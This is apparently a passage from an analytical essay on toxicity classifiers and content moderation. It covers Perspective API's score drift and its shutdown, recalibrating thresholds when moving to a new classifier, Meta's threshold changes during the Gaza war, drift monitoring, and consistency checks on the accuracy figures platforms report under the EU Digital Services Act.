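The best evidence on model changes comes from Perspective. Jigsaw retrained it without giving users version numbers. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 English sentences, in February 2023. The dataset's creators had scored the sentences before September 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the score range.

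| Perspective score | Sentences in 2020 | The same sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a platform would have flagged half as many of these sentences in 2023 as in 2020. At 0.75, it would have flagged about a fifth as many. (The paper's headline figure, a 49% fall in toxic prompts, concerns only the openings of the sentences. The paper's own counts, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%.)

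The drop would probably be smaller on a real stream. High scores are rare in ordinary text, so a set with 25,000 of them is likely to include many sentences that the old model scored too high, and almost any new model would lower those scores. For example, the score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The largest falls were mostly for text with non-American names or technical terms, and the largest rises were for text with obscenities. The updates seem to have removed some bad errors, but nobody labeled the sentences, so we can't tell from the study how precision and recall changed overall.

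Another result largely avoids this sampling problem. RealToxicityPrompts also used language models to generate 25 continuations of each prompt, then averaged the highest toxicity score from each set across prompts. Pozzobon (2023) reports in a summary of the study that this "expected maximum toxicity" for GPT-3 on toxic prompts was 0.75 at first and 0.62 after rescoring. The continuations were identical, so the whole difference came from changes in Perspective.

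Some harm categories moved more than others. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the average distance that scores would have to move to turn the 2020 distribution into the 2023 one:

| Attribute | Distance |
|---|---|
| Threat | 0.189 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.153 |
| Toxicity | 0.097 |
| Profanity | 0.093 |
| Flirtation | 0.046 |

Threat scores moved twice as far as profanity scores, so a platform using the same threshold for both would have had a different problem in each category. The distances don't show which direction the scores moved or how many texts crossed a given threshold.

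Scores could also change quickly. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of its 37 models with a single version of Perspective. The ranking by share of toxic output changed in 24 places.

### Moving a threshold to a new classifier

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Some customers have its scoring scale built into their software. The comment system Talk, for example, has a default threshold of 0.8 on that scale, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Talk warns people whose comments score above the threshold, and holds a comment for a moderator if the rewritten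 version still scores above it.

An operator who connects a new classifier and leaves the threshold at 0.7 or 0.8 may be changing its policy without knowing it. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on data that was half toxic, and a new classifier may use a different mix or a different scale. The operator should carry over a chosen error rate instead of the number:

1. Label a sample of the platform's own texts in each language and harm category.
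2. Score every text with both classifiers, before Perspective closes.
3. Calculate Perspective's false positive rate and recall at the old threshold in each group, and decide which rate to keep or change.
4. Find the threshold at which the new classifier has the chosen rate in each group.
5. Check the new thresholds on labeled texts that played no part in choosing them.

Suppose an operator does this with 2,000 harmless and 200 harmful texts per group and chooses to control false positives. Each pair in these invented results gives the false positive rate, then recall.

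| Group | Perspective at 0.7 | New classifier at 0.7 | New threshold | New classifier at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English insults | 2% / 60% | 0.4% / 40% | 0.45 | 2% / 66% |
| English threats | 0.5% / 50% | 1.5% / 72% | 0.86 | 0.5% / 58% |
| German insults | 9% / 78% | 0.5% / 38% | 0.42 | 2% / 61% |

If the operator kept 0.7, recall on English insults would fall by 20 points and false positives for threats would triple. The operator chose not to match the old rate for German because Perspective scored German too high. Matching the old recall can also preserve a fault. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

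The sample should include long comments. Perspective had an undocumented limit and scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a new classifier may catch abuse that Perspective never processed.

An operator with few labels can set the new classifier's threshold so that it flags as many comments as Perspective on the same traffic, then label only the comments that only one of them flags. Suppose each flags 1,000 of 100,000 comments, with 700 flagged by both. Those 700 don't need labels because they affect both classifiers' counts equally. If 90 of the 300 comments flagged only by Perspective are harmful, compared with 150 of the 300 flagged only by the new classifier, the new classifier catches 60 more harmful comments and makes 60 fewer false positives.

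After Perspective closes, operators will have to rely on stored scores. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores, collected between May and August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release includes only identifiers for the texts, so users have to get the texts themselves from the original datasets. They can then compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same items, but a new threshold that matches the old one on public datasets may not match it on a platform's own comments.

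Moving to OpenAI's endpoint would not end the problem. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind it and warns that policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". When it launched the current model, OpenAI promised that scores would be "significantly more consistent" across future models, but it gives no figure for how far they may move. Hartmann and colleagues also object that developers call the model as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can refer to a different model after an update.

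If the old and new models are both calibrated on a platform's traffic, a threshold based on the cost rule remains correct. But if the new model separates harmful from harmless texts better, recall and the number of flags at a threshold of 0.7 will probably change, so an operator with a recall target or a fixed number of reviewers would still need a new threshold.

### When Meta moved its own thresholds

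Operators also change thresholds on purpose. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), published in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2023, reported that Meta normally hid comments that its system judged at least 80% likely to break its rules. After the October 7 attack, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in part of the Middle East, and later to 25% in the Palestinian territories only. A December 2023 letter from the office of US Senator Elizabeth Warren repeats these figures.

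Meta has confirmed some of this. It told the Oversight Board that it had lowered the confidence thresholds of its hate speech, incitement and bullying classifiers for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, and had not restored them by December 11. The Board's ruling gives no numbers. According to a second letter from the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), Meta again acknowledged lowering thresholds in its reply to her but did not mention a separate one for the Palestinian territories. The 25% figure therefore rests on the *Journal*'s reporting, which other accounts repeat.

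A Meta spokesperson told the *Journal* that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so Meta lowered the threshold to match its results elsewhere, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. That goal gives readers in each region similar protection, but authors in the region with more abuse have more comments wrongly hidden.

Bayes' rule shows how much more common abuse would have to be to justify the change. If the scores were calibrated in normal times, a score of 0.8 meant odds of 4 to 1 that a comment broke the rules, and a score of 0.25 meant odds of 1 to 3. For a comment scored 0.25 to be as likely to break the rules as one scored 0.8 was before, the prior odds would have to be 12 times as high. For the 40% threshold, they would have to be six times as high. If the odds had only quadrupled, the 25% threshold would be justified only if Meta also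 considered a missed comment three times as bad as before, relative to a wrongly hidden one.

The lower thresholds can't have affected all languages equally. Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools performed poorly on the Palestinian Arabic dialect, so a lower threshold probably added many mistakes there. According to a *Journal* passage quoted by The Intercept (2023), Meta had also not been using its hostile-Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data. Lowering that classifier's threshold would have had no effect on those comments while it was off.

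By April 2024 Meta said it had lifted "most" of its temporary measures, but 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta’s Letter* (2024) criticizes the lack of evidence for this. An operator who lowers a threshold in an emergency should set an end date when making the change, and label a sample of the extra flags while it is in force.

Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content. He acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful content as a result. Meta later reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March. It had also switched off some error-prone systems and improved others, so the higher thresholds don't account for the whole reduction.

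Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. But Meta had also loosened its rules on hate, so we can't tell from removal counts how much of the drop came from the new threshold.

### A monitoring routine

An operator can detect most drift with four measurements, each separate for every language and harm category.

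Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it every time they add a model. A platform could rescore one every week. Because the texts never change, any change in their scores has to come from the model or the software around it. The set should include many texts near the threshold, where a small change in score can change the decision. The platform should also score the set several times at the start to learn how much the scores vary without an update, since some of Tuteliq Detect's decisions changed between Tuzhykov's runs on the same release.

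Operators can avoid surprise updates by running a model whose version they control, as Hartmann and colleagues advise for new research projects. But a frozen model doesn't learn new slang, which makes the other measurements more important.

Flag rates require no labels, so an operator can check them daily. In a language with 10,000 comments a day and a flag rate of 1%, chance alone produces roughly 80 to 120 flags a day, and 150 would be a reason to investigate. A language with 200 comments a day gets about two flags a day, so the operator has to compare months instead of days.

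If annotators label 200 random flagged texts each month, a drop in precision from 80% to 70% is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Estimating recall also requires labels for texts that score below the threshold, weighted by score band as described earlier. Each batch should include some texts from previous months, and the annotators should not know which ones. If they label those texts differently the second time, the policy or the annotators' standards have changed.

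Together, these measurements usually point to a cause:

| Scores on the fixed set | Flag rate | Labeled sample | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Usually changed | Recall and false positive rate changed | New model |
| Same | Higher | Precision higher, recall the same | More harm |
| Same | Same or slightly lower | Recall lower | New slang or code words |
| Same | Same | Old texts get different labels | New policy or annotators' standards |

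Appeal reversals require no extra review, because reviewers have to decide appeals anyway, but appeals are a biased sample of removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments in each of two languages, and 200 removals in each are mistakes. Authors appeal half of the mistaken removals in the first language and a tenth in the second. They also appeal a tenth of the correct removals in both. Reviewers then reverse 100 of 180 appeals in the first language and 20 of 100 in the second. The reversal rates are 56% and 20%, although precision is 80% in both languages.

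Many people can't appeal at all. When The Markup tested Instagram with comments designed to break its rules on spam and bullying, Instagram hid most of them without notifying the commenters or offering a review. Human Rights Watch documented more than 300 cases in which Instagram or Facebook users couldn't appeal because the process malfunctioned. Appeals also rarely reveal missed harm, since most come from people whose texts the platform acted on. A sudden rise in reversals in one language is still a reason to label more texts in that language, if the appeal process hasn't changed.

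## Checking the accuracy figures that platforms publish

A platform can run all of these checks on its own texts. Outsiders can independently audit the few classifiers that anyone can query, but for the rest they have to rely on what the platform publishes. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation, and the largest ones have to give separate figures for each official language.

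### What the law and the template require

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by each official language of the member states. Arabic is not one of the EU's 24 official languages, a gap that Haj Taleb, in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, calls a structural blind spot. A platform can therefore comply fully without revealing anything about its errors in Arabic.

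*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall in a common template, with separate rows for each classifier, and to describe in words how they calculated them. The first reports in this format cover July to December 2025. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, they appeared in February 2026, and most of the largest platforms published a second round in August.

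The template has no column for the threshold, the harm category or the number of labeled texts. Suppose a platform reports 97% precision in both German and Maltese, after checking 5,000 German removals and 100 Maltese ones. The 95% confidence interval is 96.5% to 97.4% for German but 91.5% to 99.0% for Maltese. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell that mistaken removals could be nearly three times as common in Maltese.

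Platforms are also instructed to report all three measures "for automatically removed content". This works for precision, but recall would always be 100%, because removed content includes no posts that the classifier missed. Each platform therefore has to decide which other posts to count, and readers can't compare figures from platforms that decide differently.

Another rule excludes image-only violations from the language figures, so a platform with a very accurate nudity classifier could report higher precision overall than in any single language.

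### The first harmonized reports

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) assessed the first reports from eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. LinkedIn covered 22 (although the paper says elsewhere that it reported by country), and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

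Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Accuracy figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, because they can hide low precision in a minority language. If 95% of a country's removals are in the majority language, with 97% precision, and 5% are in a minority language, with 60% precision, the country's overall precision is about 95%.

Trujillo and colleagues report only each platform's overall figures. To compare German with Maltese, readers have to open the platforms' files or use Kieran Maynard's dashboard, which combines the reports of 33 services. The dashboard omits the platforms' contextual notes, where a platform may have explained how it measured recall, so readers still need the original files.

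Even the overall figures contain a clue about how each platform drew its sample. If a platform calculated accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $r$ on the same posts, the share of those posts that broke the rules must be

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-r) + r\,\dfrac{1-P}{P}}.$$

The numerator is the share of all posts that the system got wrong. The denominator is the number of errors (misses plus wrongful flags) per post that broke the rules. The last column below shows the formula's result for the published figures.

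| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
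| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

Violations are rare in ordinary posts, so Facebook's and Instagram's figures fit a sample of ordinary traffic. X's, Pinterest's and TikTok's look more like results on posts already flagged as suspicious. The gap between Facebook's recall of 52% and TikTok's 93.8% may exist only because Facebook counted misses that TikTok left out.

A system that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate as YouTube's on the same posts. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that the company probably defined recall in an unusual way.

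Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all describe the same posts. With 94% precision, wrongful flags can make up at most 6% of all posts, and with 95% recall, misses can make up at most 5%. Accuracy must then be at least 89%, or 88% allowing for rounding. Averaging over several classifiers or countries wouldn't explain the difference unless the platform weighted the three measures differently. According to the *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, a second version replaced the February report on April 1, so anyone quoting a figure should name the version.

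Trujillo and colleagues gave Snapchat's report the top mark for consistency, but found that it differed sharply from the DSA's public database of moderation decisions. The report lists about 20 million actions that Snapchat took on its own initiative against violations of its terms, while the database contains only 690,000. For user content on YouTube, the figures are about 30 million in the report and 170,000 in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

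The researchers recommend that software check every report before publication. That check could easily include the test that Snapchat's figures fail. But *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that platforms don't have to record the language of the content they moderate, so nobody can use the database to recalculate error rates by language.

### What TikTok's 97.6% leaves open

Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* summarizes TikTok's report for the same six months. TikTok removed about 112 million items, including videos, comments and advertisements. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of their decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". If those percentages apply to all 112 million items, automated systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million of them.

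The 93.8% is identical to the recall that Trujillo and colleagues list for TikTok. TikTok therefore probably calculated recall as the software's share of all the violations that TikTok acted on. Its accuracy figure supports this. If the test contained only correct automated removals, mistaken ones and violations that people caught, accuracy would be

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{P}+\dfrac{1}{r}-1} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{0.976}+\dfrac{1}{0.938}-1} = 91.7\%,$$

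which matches the reported 91.8% within rounding. Recall of this kind leaves out every violation that neither the software nor a person found. It could be 94% in a language where TikTok misses most of the harm.

"Later confirmed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that reviewers checked a random sample of removals, or only that nobody appealed successfully. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for an April-to-September period before the template took effect used the number of appeals and successful appeals in each country to represent X's possible error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them by mistake, and 24 of those mistakes are reversed on appeal. Counting every other removal as correct gives a precision of 97.6%, although the true figure is 80%.

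A random sample avoids this problem, but the reviewers must be able to read the language. In the same report, X listed 1,117 moderators whose primary working language was English, one whose primary language was Bulgarian, and one more with Bulgarian as a secondary language. If either Bulgarian speaker had made the original decision, at most one other person on the team could have checked it.

### Equal precision, unequal recall

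In this invented example, a platform uses one threshold for German and Maltese, but harmful comments score lower in Maltese. The figures are per million comments in each language.

| | German | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Comments removed automatically | 833 | 417 |
| Harmful comments among those removed | 800 | 400 |
| Precision | 96% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 99.98% | 99.94% |
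| Missed comments that users report and staff remove | 50 | 25 |
| Recall, counting only the harm that the platform found | 94% | 94% |
| Recall, counting all harm | 80% | 40% |

The platform could truthfully publish 96% precision and almost 100% accuracy in both languages. If it measured recall as TikTok appears to have done, it could also publish 94% recall in both. Yet before users report any, it leaves up 600 harmful comments in Maltese and 200 in German. Maltese speakers report few of the 600, perhaps because earlier reports achieved nothing, which raises the published recall.

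A random sample of 2,000 comments that the software left up would contain, on average, 0.4 harmful comments in German and 1.2 in Maltese. These counts are too small to show the difference reliably, so the platform would need the weighted sampling by score band described earlier.

### Pooled categories

A platform's overall precision figure mostly reflects its most common kinds of removal. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the number of posts removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, before the template applied.

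| Category | Posts removed | Removed by automation | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 10,881,509 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 2,699,160 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 453,083 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 199,250 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 75,997 | 11% |
| All categories, including others | 23,800,120 | 19,339,681 | 81% |

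Spam made up 56% of the automated removals, while hate, bullying and violence together made up less than 4%. If half of the automated removals in those three categories were mistakes and 98% of the rest were correct, overall precision would still be 96%, the figure Facebook reported for the following six months. The overall figure therefore can't rule out poor precision in those categories, though nothing suggests that Facebook's hate classifiers are that bad.

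Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also gives worldwide precision figures, defined as the percentage of all removals that were correct, of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The DSA reports for a period that includes those three months give 96% and 97%. Both sets may be right, since the first covers all removals worldwide and the second covers automated moderation in the EU. Anyone quoting Meta's precision should therefore specify which removals it covers. Meta also expresses the worldwide error as less than 0.1% of all content produced, which is much smaller than the error rate among removals because most content is never removed.

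### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation. It said these systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. These figures measure coverage, and the announcement gives no error rates for any language. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

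In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the company's new moderation systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers "on average" and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports both accounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

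An AI system could make fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but more in languages other than English. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 70 in English and 30 in other languages, and the AI makes 47 in English and 40 in the others. The total falls by 13%, but mistakes outside English rise by a third.

The average improvement may also be smaller than it sounds. If human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, then 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations caught would mean 87 wrongful removals and 990 correct ones, raising precision from 90% to 92%. Meta's statement doesn't make clear whether "mistakes" includes missed violations as well as wrongful removals.

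The employees' account has a different weakness, because people who work on moderation see the cases that go wrong and can't easily judge from those how often the system is right. Outside counts are also inconclusive. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) mentions that a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate of recorded takedowns rose sixfold, but this could partly reflect more people contacting the group, and the counts don't show which takedowns were mistakes.

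Meta could settle the dispute by giving the same random posts in each language to the AI and to human reviewers. Native speakers who work on neither the AI nor the review team would then judge the decisions without knowing whether the AI or a person made them. The sample would have to include posts that both the AI and the reviewers left up, and Meta would have to publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately for each language.

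Even a small test of this kind can find serious problems. If 10% of human removals are wrong, checking about 200 removals by people and 200 by the AI gives an 80% chance of detecting that the AI's error rate is twice as high. Detecting an error rate 13% lower than the human rate would take about 7,900 of each, so Meta probably couldn't confirm the average improvement it claims in every small language, but it could still show that accuracy hadn't become much worse in any of them.

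The DSA reports will provide some evidence sooner. Facebook's figures for the second half of 2026 are due by the end of February 2027, and readers can compare them, language by language, with those for the second half of 2025. The comparison won't cover languages such as Arabic and Hindi. It also won't show whether AI is better than the people it replaced unless Meta reports its reviewers' accuracy too, which the template allows but doesn't require.

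### What a report should state

For each language and harm category, a platform should publish:

- the classifier's version, the threshold for each action, and the date of any change to either;
- the number of texts that the system scored, removed automatically and sent to a person;
- the number of texts that annotators labeled above and below the threshold, and how the platform chose them;
- precision, recall and the false positive rate, with the counts behind them and confidence intervals;
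- the estimated prevalence of the harm in all texts, including those that nobody reported;
- who labeled the sample, under which version of the rules, how often they agreed, and whether they could see the original decision;
- appeals and reversals, as separate figures that play no part in calculating precision.
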